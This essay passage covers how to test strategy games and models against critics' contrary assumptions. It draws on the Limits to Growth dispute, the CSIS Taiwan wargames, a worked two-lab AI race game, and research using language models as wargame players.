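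The MIT team's model, World3, links population, farming, industry, pollution and nonrenewable resources. More people need more food and goods. Producing these uses up resources and causes pollution, which reduces harvests and shortens lives. In the standard run, the world continues much as it had since 1900 until resources run short in the middle of the twenty-first century. Industry, food and population then fall steeply.

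The team also tried more hopeful assumptions. When they doubled the resources, the extra industry produced enough pollution to cause a collapse anyway. They added nuclear power and recycling, strict pollution control, doubled harvests and perfectly effective birth control, but according to *Major Global Modeling Studies*, no combination of these technologies delayed the collapse beyond 2100. The team wrote that they did not expect their broad conclusions to be "substantially altered by further revisions".

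Thirteen researchers at the Science Policy Research Unit of the University of Sussex altered the models within about a year. *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025) traces the dispute. The Sussex group used a contrary assumption, one that a well-informed critic would substitute for one of the designers' own. They assumed that technology improves every year in every part of the model. Christopher Freeman, one of the group, reported that this "has the effect of indefinitely postponing the catastrophes".

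The MIT team had already assumed better technology, but only as a single improvement. Demand that grows every year eventually overtakes any single improvement, however large. The Sussex version made such a difference because its technology also improved every year, so it could keep up with demand.

| Assumption | When the metal runs out |
|---|---|
| Use grows by 3% a year | After 47 years |
| Use grows by 3% a year, but there is twice as much metal | After 66 years |
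| Technology saves metal as fast as demand grows, so use stays level | After 100 years |
| Technology saves metal faster than demand grows, so use falls by 2% a year | Never |

Doubling the metal adds only 19 years. In the last row, all future use adds up to 50 years' worth at today's rate, so half of the metal stays in the ground. World3 is far more complicated, but the two teams disagreed about much the same choice.

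The MIT team replied that they had accounted for technology. They explained in a later edition that World3 included advances in medicine, birth control, farming and the discovery of new resources. Users could switch on others, such as recycling, in whatever year they liked. The team did not make such progress automatic because they didn't believe it would happen by itself. They wrote that technology is not a "cost free, purely beneficial, miraculous force". They also pointed out, a little sarcastically, that anyone who puts exponential technologies into a model will find that exponential growth is possible.

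The charge of circularity also applies to the critics, because the Sussex group's happy ending followed from their assumption just as the collapse had followed from MIT's. Neither run could show how fast technology would really improve. But the Sussex group did show that the collapse depended on a disputable claim about technology, and readers could then look for evidence about that claim.

Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, found weaknesses in both the model and the criticism of it. Other critics also reached very different results by substituting assumptions they considered equally plausible, and many thought the model neglected people's ability to adapt. But Hecox complained that the critics had not justified ignoring an important delay: societies may notice a problem only when it is too late to fix. The MIT team's own runs illustrate this, since a set of policies that stabilised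 the world when introduced in 1975 failed when introduced in 2000.

The critics could do all this only because they had the model. Dennis and Donella Meadows, who co-wrote the book, visited Sussex in July 1972 and handed over technical reports. A few other groups of critics also saw drafts early. The book had come out in March 1972 with the help of a public relations firm, but the full technical documentation took more than two and a half years to appear. During that time, most readers couldn't check the book's conclusion.

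Even with the full documentation, some of the assumptions are hard to find. Brian Hayes rebuilt World3 line by line for *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) and counted about 150 equations and more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. For example, the modellers chose to multiply the effects of health care, food, pollution and crowding on life expectancy rather than add them. This meant that life expectancy would fall to zero if health care did, so they also had to add a rule that keeps it between 20 and 80 years. Hayes agreed that growth has limits, but he judged the model "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument".

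One great advantage of World3 over a role-playing game is that people can compare its output with fifty years of data. Turner (2008) made this comparison for 1970 to 2000 in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* and, according to Hayes, reported a close match. Herrington (2022) repeated the comparison with a later version of the model. She notes that the scenario based on historical averages ends in collapse, while the scenario in which the world stabilises departs significantly from historical trends.

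A good match up to 2000 is weaker support than it sounds, because the business-as-usual scenario mainly shows growth until welfare stops rising around 2020 and the collapse begins around 2030. A version in which technology prevents the collapse would also mainly show growth over that period. Data that could distinguish the two are only now becoming available.

Some of the MIT team's numbers were wrong in any case. The team projected a world population of 7 billion by 2002, when the real figure was about 6.3 billion. The critics in the Sussex group had found an important assumption, but they weren't better forecasters. According to MacNeil, one of them had expected the MIT projection to be too low.

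### The battle for Taiwan, 24 times

Military wargamers have varied their assumptions on purpose more than the designers of AI games have. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe 24 runs of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, which they conducted for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

The CSIS wargame's designers listed their assumptions and the alternatives to them. Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* counts three runs of the base scenario and 21 with something changed. Written rules, rather than the personal judgement of expert referees, decided results such as how many missiles got through a ship's defences. Keeping the rules the same makes it much easier to attribute a different ending to a different assumption, although the players' choices still varied.

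University of Navarra's *Conflict in the Strait of Taiwan* explains that the base scenario used the values the team thought most likely. China's invasion failed in that scenario and under the optimistic assumptions. Under the pessimistic ones, the fighting tended to last longer, and many runs reached a stalemate. There were also two extreme scenarios, one called Ragnarok and one in which Taiwan fought alone. China won the second.

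The result held under many changes in assumptions, but not all. Whether the United States joins the war matters more than most of the military details. An official deciding what to worry about would learn more from that comparison than from the overall score.

CSIS's summary of *The First Battle of the Next War* reports that the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion "in most scenarios". That result depends on which scenarios the team chose to run, so it shouldn't be read as a probability. If the team had run twenty games of the version in which Taiwan fights alone, China would have won most of the games. Three runs of the base scenario are also too few to show the effect of luck. If China had a one-in-five chance of winning each run, it would still win none of the three about half the time.

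CSIS estimated that the American side, even in victory, lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships, and concluded that Washington must strengthen deterrence at once. A defeat would have supported the same recommendation. Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) instead treated the losses as a "dose of reality" for people who talked of defending Taiwan.

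Some of the assumptions are debatable. Vermilion China singles out the assumption that China's amphibious forces, which have never attempted an operation like this, are as competent as American forces were late in the Second World War. A critic could ask for a run with less competent Chinese forces, and the rules would allow it.

Assumptions that stay the same in every run are harder to notice. All 24 runs began with an invasion, although China has other ways to put pressure on Taiwan. The same three researchers later studied a blockade, and CSIS's *Report Launch* describes 26 runs of the blockade game. At the launch, one of the team called an invasion a "very dangerous course of action with many pitfalls". If China's leaders agree, the first game carefully examined a scenario that may never occur.

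The 2023 game also assumed that the war would stay conventional. In 2024, CSIS and a wargaming laboratory at MIT relaxed that assumption in a game set in 2028, which let the American and Chinese teams use nuclear weapons. Fang (2024) reports in *China, US Could Go to Nuclear War Over Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* that teams used them in eight of the 15 runs. The defence of Taiwan had held up under many changes to missiles, bases and allies, but it looked very different once nuclear weapons were allowed.

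The AI games also leave some assumptions unchanged. Kwa's two sessions changed which government was cautious, but superintelligence was still only months away in "Optimal China", as it is in the standard exercise. Dean Ball's former colleagues, who thought runaway self-improvement unlikely, would want to change that assumption first. Running more sessions with different kinds of government would not address objections to the timeline.

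Comparing games by different teams helps because each team holds different things fixed. CIMSEC's *Red Dragon Rising* (2024) reviewed wargames about Taiwan held between 2016 and 2023. Their endings ranged from a swift Taiwanese surrender to a bloody Chinese failure, about as wide a range as the CSIS team got by deliberately varying its own game. It also found that American and Taiwanese chances in these games got worse over those years. The growth of China's armed forces could explain the trend, but designers may also have become more pessimistic about Taiwan and written harder games.

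## How to test a game's rules against contrary assumptions

Thomas Kwa's two sessions of the AI Futures exercise ended differently, but too much had changed between them to show which change mattered. Designers can avoid much of this doubt by planning the comparison before anyone plays. A full test has six steps:

1. List every rule that affects the ending, with the claim it makes about the world.
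2. Ask informed critics to write the contrary assumptions.
3. Record the results that designers and critics expect from each version.
4. Change one assumption in each variant.
5. Recruit fresh players, and an adjudicator who doesn't know what result anyone expects.
6. Publish the rules, the variants and every ending.

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but none of the well-known AI strategy games seems to have gone through all six.

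### A game with two labs

An invented game small enough to solve on paper can illustrate the steps. Two labs each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or slow down. The winner gets a prize worth 100. If both labs make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50 on average. If only one lab races, it wins. The chance of catastrophe is 40% if both race, 30% if one does and 5% if neither does. In a catastrophe, neither lab gets the prize and each loses L.

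If both labs race, they avoid catastrophe 60% of the time, so each can expect 0.6 × 50 = 30 from the prize, minus 0.4L for the risk of catastrophe. A lone racer can expect 0.7 × 100 = 70, minus 0.3L, while its rival wins nothing and bears the same risk. If both slow down, each can expect 0.95 × 50 = 47.5, minus 0.05L.

| A lab's expected payoff | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| If it races | 30 − 0.4L | 70 − 0.3L |
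| If it slows down | −0.3L | 47.5 − 0.05L |

Against a rival that slows down, racing adds 22.5 to expected prize money and 0.25L to expected losses, so it pays better than slowing down if L is below 90. Against a rival that races, racing adds 30 to expected prize money and only 0.1L to expected losses, so it pays better if L is below 300.

When L is below 90, each lab does best by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. Between 90 and 300, each lab does best by matching its rival. Above 300, each does best by slowing down, whatever its rival does.

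In the middle range, the better choice depends heavily on how likely a lab thinks its rival is to race. At L = 200, the lab should slow down unless it puts that probability above about 73%. At L = 100, a probability of just over 11% is enough to make racing the better choice.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find similar ranges in a model where two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that research. The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable and they hold back. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last.

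### Listing the rules and their claims

| Rule in the two-lab game | What it claims about the world |
|---|---|
| A lone racer takes the whole prize | Coming second in AI is worth nothing |
| The chance of catastrophe is much higher when labs race | Most of the danger comes from haste |
| A catastrophe costs each lab L | Disaster is worse than losing by exactly this much |
| Each lab chooses once, in secret | Labs can't watch one another or respond |

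Writing the claim beside the rule exposes assumptions that look like technical details. At L = 0, for example, a catastrophe is no worse than coming second. Published models have made this assumption too. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, a 2016 model of AI races by Armstrong and others gives every firm zero after a disaster. A setting called enmity determines how much a firm values a rival's safe victory, and at full enmity that value is also zero.

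A player of Intelligence Rising who cares only about winning will also act as if L were zero, because neither a catastrophe nor a rival's safe AI counts as a win.

Secrecy can also favour racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more trouble holding back when they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Rules that let teams hide their research, like those in Intelligence Rising, therefore belong on the list.

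The list can leave out anything that wouldn't change the ending if the designers reversed it. Treanor and colleagues developed a method for tracing a game's meaning to particular rules, which can help with borderline cases.

Designers can list the dice targets in an afternoon. Listing facilitators' rulings takes more work, because somebody has to write down the important ones during each session and add them to the list before the next.

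### Critics as co-designers

Designers who write the other side's assumptions may choose ones they already know how to answer. It is safer to ask people who reject the game's conclusion to write the replacement rules, including the numbers, and to let them veto a variant that misstates their view.

A critic of the two-lab game might think the danger depends on how hard AI is to control rather than how fast labs build it, and so set the chance of catastrophe at 5% whatever the labs do. A lab that races alone then expects 95 − 0.05L and its rival expects −0.05L, while two labs that make the same choice each expect 47.5 − 0.05L. Racing is the better choice for each lab at every value of L, so the labs still race, but racing is no more dangerous than slowing down.

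Another critic might doubt that the winner takes everything, as many players of Intelligence Rising did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes the second firm's market share as an explicit number in its model, expected to be close to zero. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also lets the winner's advantage vary, and cites work by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that challenges the idea of a decisive advantage.

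Suppose this second critic gives a lone racer 60 and its rival 40, and keeps the original chances of catastrophe. The lone racer can then expect 0.7 × 60 − 0.3L = 42 − 0.3L, and its rival can expect 28 − 0.3L. If the rival slows down, slowing down too yields 47.5 − 0.05L, which is better than racing even at L = 0. If the rival races, racing too adds 2 to a player's expected gains and 0.1L to its expected losses, so racing is better only when L is below 20. When L is above 20, slowing down is better whatever the rival does.

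| Version | Racing always pays best | Slowing always pays best | Chance of catastrophe if both race | If both slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | L below 90 | L above 300 | 40% | 5% |
| Speed doesn't affect danger | Any L | Never | 5% | 5% |
| Lone racer gets 60, rival 40 | Never | L above 20 | 40% | 5% |

The original game combines two claims, that labs will race and that racing causes catastrophes. Each critic's version changes only one of these claims. The first removes the extra danger of racing, and the second removes most of the reason to race.

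Catastrophe can also happen without a race. If the chance of catastrophe when both labs slow down were 25% in the second critic's version, slowing down would still always be the best choice above L = 90, but a quarter of the games in which both labs did so would end in catastrophe. Anyone who argues that competition leads to disaster therefore has to support both the claim that competition makes labs race and the claim that racing causes catastrophe. Players' decisions to race are evidence only for the first claim.

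Working with critics takes time and probably money. Some will disagree with one another about what the contrary assumption should be, and some will refuse to help with a game they regard as propaganda. The designers also choose whom to invite, so they could pick critics who disagree with them only slightly.

### Recording what everyone expects

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which about 340 people played a simple AI race in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied the race.

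Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between maximums of 60% and 90%. They also expected people's general attitudes to risk to predict their choices, but found no significant relationship between the two.

On further analysis, the researchers found that people tended to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, or when they had fallen behind. These patterns are plausible but need testing in a new experiment, because the researchers looked for them after the original predictions had failed. Readers can distinguish these later findings from the original predictions only because those predictions were on record.

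Fernández Domingos and Han also suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure. Their experiment didn't test this, because the competition was the same in every version and only the risk changed.

For the two-lab game, the predictions come from algebra. At L = 50, racing always gives the higher payoff under the original rules, while slowing down always does in the second version, where a lone racer gets only 60. If people playing the second version raced anyway, the explanation would have to come from the players rather than the payoffs. Perhaps they arrived expecting a race.

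Recording predictions takes very little effort, though a wrong prediction may be embarrassing. Critics should record theirs too, since they can explain away an unwelcome result as easily as designers can.

### One change at a time

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a design of this kind with large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) as the players. In each round, two players choose whether to attack, and the game ends once either does. A player does best by attacking a peaceful opponent, but both prefer peace to attacking each other. Each variant changed one thing, and the models played each version 80 times.

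| Version | Games that ended in conflict |
|---|---|
| Two players who don't know how long the game will last | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Players know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Players can exchange messages | 42.5% |

Every version had a limit of ten rounds, so telling players about the limit changed only what they knew. The rise from 65% to 100% is therefore good evidence that a known ending made these players more aggressive. Designers of Intelligence Rising could test their last-turn effect by ending some sessions at a random point, as in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where each round from the fifth onward had a 20% chance of being the last.

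Changing one assumption at a time makes results easier to interpret, but it can miss interactions between changes. Suppose someone agrees with both critics of the two-lab game, so that a lone racer gets 60 and its rival 40, and the chance of catastrophe is always 5%. A lone racer can then expect 57 and its rival 38, while each lab can expect 47.5 if both make the same choice, all minus 0.05L. Racing is again the better choice whatever the other lab does, because sharing the prize stopped the race only when racing increased the chance of catastrophe.

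Designers should add a few variants that change two assumptions at once, especially where the same people tend to dispute both. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because six disputed assumptions with two settings each make 64 versions.

### Fresh players and a blind adjudicator

People who have played before know how the game tends to end, and may race in a variant because racing worked last time. Recruiting new players avoids this problem. The organiser should also assign players to versions at random, so that one version doesn't get most of the AI researchers.

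Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran a wargame this way with 214 national security experts, who played advisers to the American president in 48 teams during a crisis with China. Changing whether China wanted to escalate affected the teams' decisions, but changing the accuracy of a new AI weapon or the training of its crew had no detectable effect. Every team faced the same accident in the second round, whatever it had recommended in the first. This kept the sessions comparable but meant that players could not prevent the accident.

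Finding fresh players is harder for AI games, because relatively few people know the field well and they are no longer fresh after playing once. Designers could save these people for the most important variants and test the others with students.

The adjudicator has to know the rules of the version in play, but doesn't need to know which version the designers believe or what result they hope for. Withholding that information prevents a designer from making treaties fail a little more often in the version where they are supposed to fail.

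*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in a study of simulated governments. An AI game master responds to what the players do, but it doesn't introduce corruption into the story, change their decisions or favour an outcome. A separate AI judge then scores the transcripts for corruption. In a tabletop exercise, one person could likewise narrate the session and another, who wasn't there, could classify the ending from the notes.

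Blinding has drawbacks too. An adjudicator who knows AI well may guess the hypothesis within an hour, while one who doesn't may make poor rulings. Designers can reduce the second problem by sending the most important actions to two outside experts, who rule on them independently. If the experts often disagree, the ending depends heavily on who adjudicates.

### Publishing the endings

If designers publish only the variants they find interesting, readers can't tell how many others they tried. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put the code and full results of 21 simulated nuclear crises online, so a critic can change a rule and rerun the simulations.

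A game with human players can't be that open, because officials may speak less freely if they expect a transcript to be published. But designers could reveal very little by publishing one line per session with the version, the decisive rulings and the ending. With such a record of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, readers could have seen how often the game ends in catastrophe.

Publication also makes it harder to find players who don't know the rules. Designers can wait to publish until a series of sessions is over, as long as they give the full list of variants to somebody independent before the first session.

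### What the test can miss

A careful test can still miss a real difference if it has too few sessions. Suppose players race in 80% of sessions under the original rules and in 50% under a variant. If the designers ran each version four times, there would be a 28% chance that the variant produced at least as many races as the original, and they might conclude that the assumption didn't matter. RAND's report on Robot Insurgency was based on four runs. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the designers would need about 39 sessions of each version, which would take about seven years at the pace of Intelligence Rising.

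Designers can get more data by testing one decision at a time. They could brief people for ten minutes, tell half of them that this is the last round, and ask only whether to deploy a risky system. These short tests leave out the pressure and relationships that build up over an afternoon, so the full game is still worth playing a few times.

A variant can also differ too little from the original game to test the critic's view. At L = 0 in the two-lab game, racing is the better reply to a slow rival as long as the lone racer gets more than about 68 of the 100. A designer who tried 90 and then 75 would see the labs race both times, and could truthfully report that the result held in both tests. It is more useful to find the number at which the result changes and ask both sides whether they think the real value is above or below it.

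A wargame about an Arctic crisis had a similar weakness. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior officers. ChatGPT's instructions gave each Russian institution a weight and adjusted the weights during play. For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. These adjustments made no meaningful difference to Russia's behaviour, but they may have been too small to show whether the balance of power in Moscow matters.

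Experienced facilitators can bring habits from the old rules into the new ones. Suppose a facilitator has run twenty games in which treaties collapsed, and then runs a variant in which they usually hold. The players propose joint inspections, which the rules don't cover, and the facilitator rules that the inspectors have caught someone cheating, because that is what usually happens. The variant then plays much like the original game despite its new rules. A blind adjudicator can make the same mistake, since it doesn't require knowing the hypothesis. Comparing rulings across versions might reveal it.

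Unlisted assumptions are the hardest to test. The invented game's table of rules omits the assumption that the two labs are equally capable, because it follows from giving both labs the same numbers. Because the labs are equal, no value of L produces a stable outcome in which one lab races and the other slows down. Roussel and colleagues give one country a lead, and in part of their model the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the other country races to catch up. A player worried about this situation would learn nothing about it from the two-lab game, however many variants they tried.

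Asking players afterwards what they wanted to do but couldn't is an easy way to find some of these assumptions. Comparing the game with one by designers who hold different views may reveal others. Roussel and colleagues are not neutral either, since two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. A model by opponents of a ban might include things that both games leave out.

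### Language models as players

Testing all 64 combinations of six assumptions, with 20 sessions of each, would take 1,280 games. People playing at the pace of Intelligence Rising would need more than a century to finish them, but language models could do it quickly and cheaply. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes an existing program that can play the roles in an open-ended wargame, decide what happens and repeat the whole game automatically.

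However, Panda and Reddie (2026) object in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models provide data on the models, not on the human behaviour behind conflicts. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement, including how players reason and influence one another under pressure, which can't be observed in a game without people.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven models play the same AI race game as the people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for one version of Gemini, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. A designer could therefore make the race look safe or reckless by choosing which model plays.

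GPT-5.4-nano isn't a good substitute for human players, even though it came very close to their average, at 54%. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among the human players. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of these patterns, while all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two of them.

Because of this lack of variety, a thousand games can contain much less information than one would expect. Chupilkin's 320 games used only four models, which differed greatly in their willingness to attack. The effects of his rule changes held within each model, which is reassuring, but playing twenty games with one model is more like asking one person twenty times than asking twenty people. More capable models may not solve this, because they are more deterministic, according to a review of earlier research in *LLM Agents as Static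 Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026).

Assigning personalities doesn't reliably restore the variety. Lamparth and colleagues found that telling older models to play pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their decisions. In discussions, the simulated teammates still showed what the researchers called a "farcical harmony". Brennan and colleagues found that a small model often favored diplomacy even when its assigned personality called for something else, though larger models followed their roles more closely.

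Models also seem to resemble people less as a game goes on. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as student teams in four crisis simulations. The models agreed with the students on 25% to 54% of decisions in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have produced about as much agreement in the second round. Most AI strategy games last longer than two rounds.

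These differences are hard to allow for because they do not always run in one direction. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that models cooperate more than people do in versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than experts in a military crisis. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at games that require coordination. Models may therefore be particularly bad substitutes for people in the middle range of the two-lab game, where each lab wants to match its rival.

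Rewording a crisis, or just running it again, also changed models' decisions in research by Shrivastava and colleagues cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). In Payne's simulated crises, Claude Sonnet 4 won every game against other models when there was no deadline, but only a third when there was one. GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning three-quarters. The scenarios differed in other ways, so the deadline may not fully explain the change, but a designer who tested only the scenarios without a deadline would have judged Claude Sonnet 4 the stronger model and missed that GPT-5.2 did better in the others.

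The instructions given to a model are also rules, and they can steer a result just as a scoring system can. Experts on Russia told Wolfe that the AI was more measured than the Kremlin tends to be. Wolfe attributes this partly to the instructions, which penalized escalation. Reporting the AI's restraint as a finding about Russia would have been misleading, because the instructions helped produce it.

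Designers who want a forecast may not need a game. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could predict what would happen to AI policies from evidence available beforehand. Giving one model all the information worked better than having several models play the people involved.

Replacing only some of the players with AI doesn't avoid these problems, because people may behave differently when they know an opponent is a machine. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people playing a number-guessing game chose zero, the number perfectly logical players would choose, more often against language models than against other people. They expected the models to reason well, and some also expected them to cooperate. A designer who fills empty seats with AI players should therefore use the same number of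 them in every version of the game.

Before people play, language models can still be used to look for loopholes, contradictions in the scenario and combinations of rules that make one strategy unbeatable. Panda and Reddie recommend this kind of stress-testing, along with using models to prepare materials and help analyse transcripts. A designer could run all 64 versions with several different models, then give human players the few whose endings changed most. This would miss some assumptions that matter only to people, so critics should be able to add variants whose endings changed little in the models' runs.

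The designer should first check that the models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. Today's best models would presumably do much better. In a game as simple as the one with two labs, a model that fully understands the game may just calculate the best reply, which the designer can already do with algebra.

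Panda and Reddie's objection is weaker for the role of the AI, which many of these games give to a player, because a person has no obvious advantage in that role. A language model playing it would at least provide evidence about a real AI system, though not necessarily about the far more powerful one in the story. The designers would still have to write the model's instructions, and a critic might want to write different ones.
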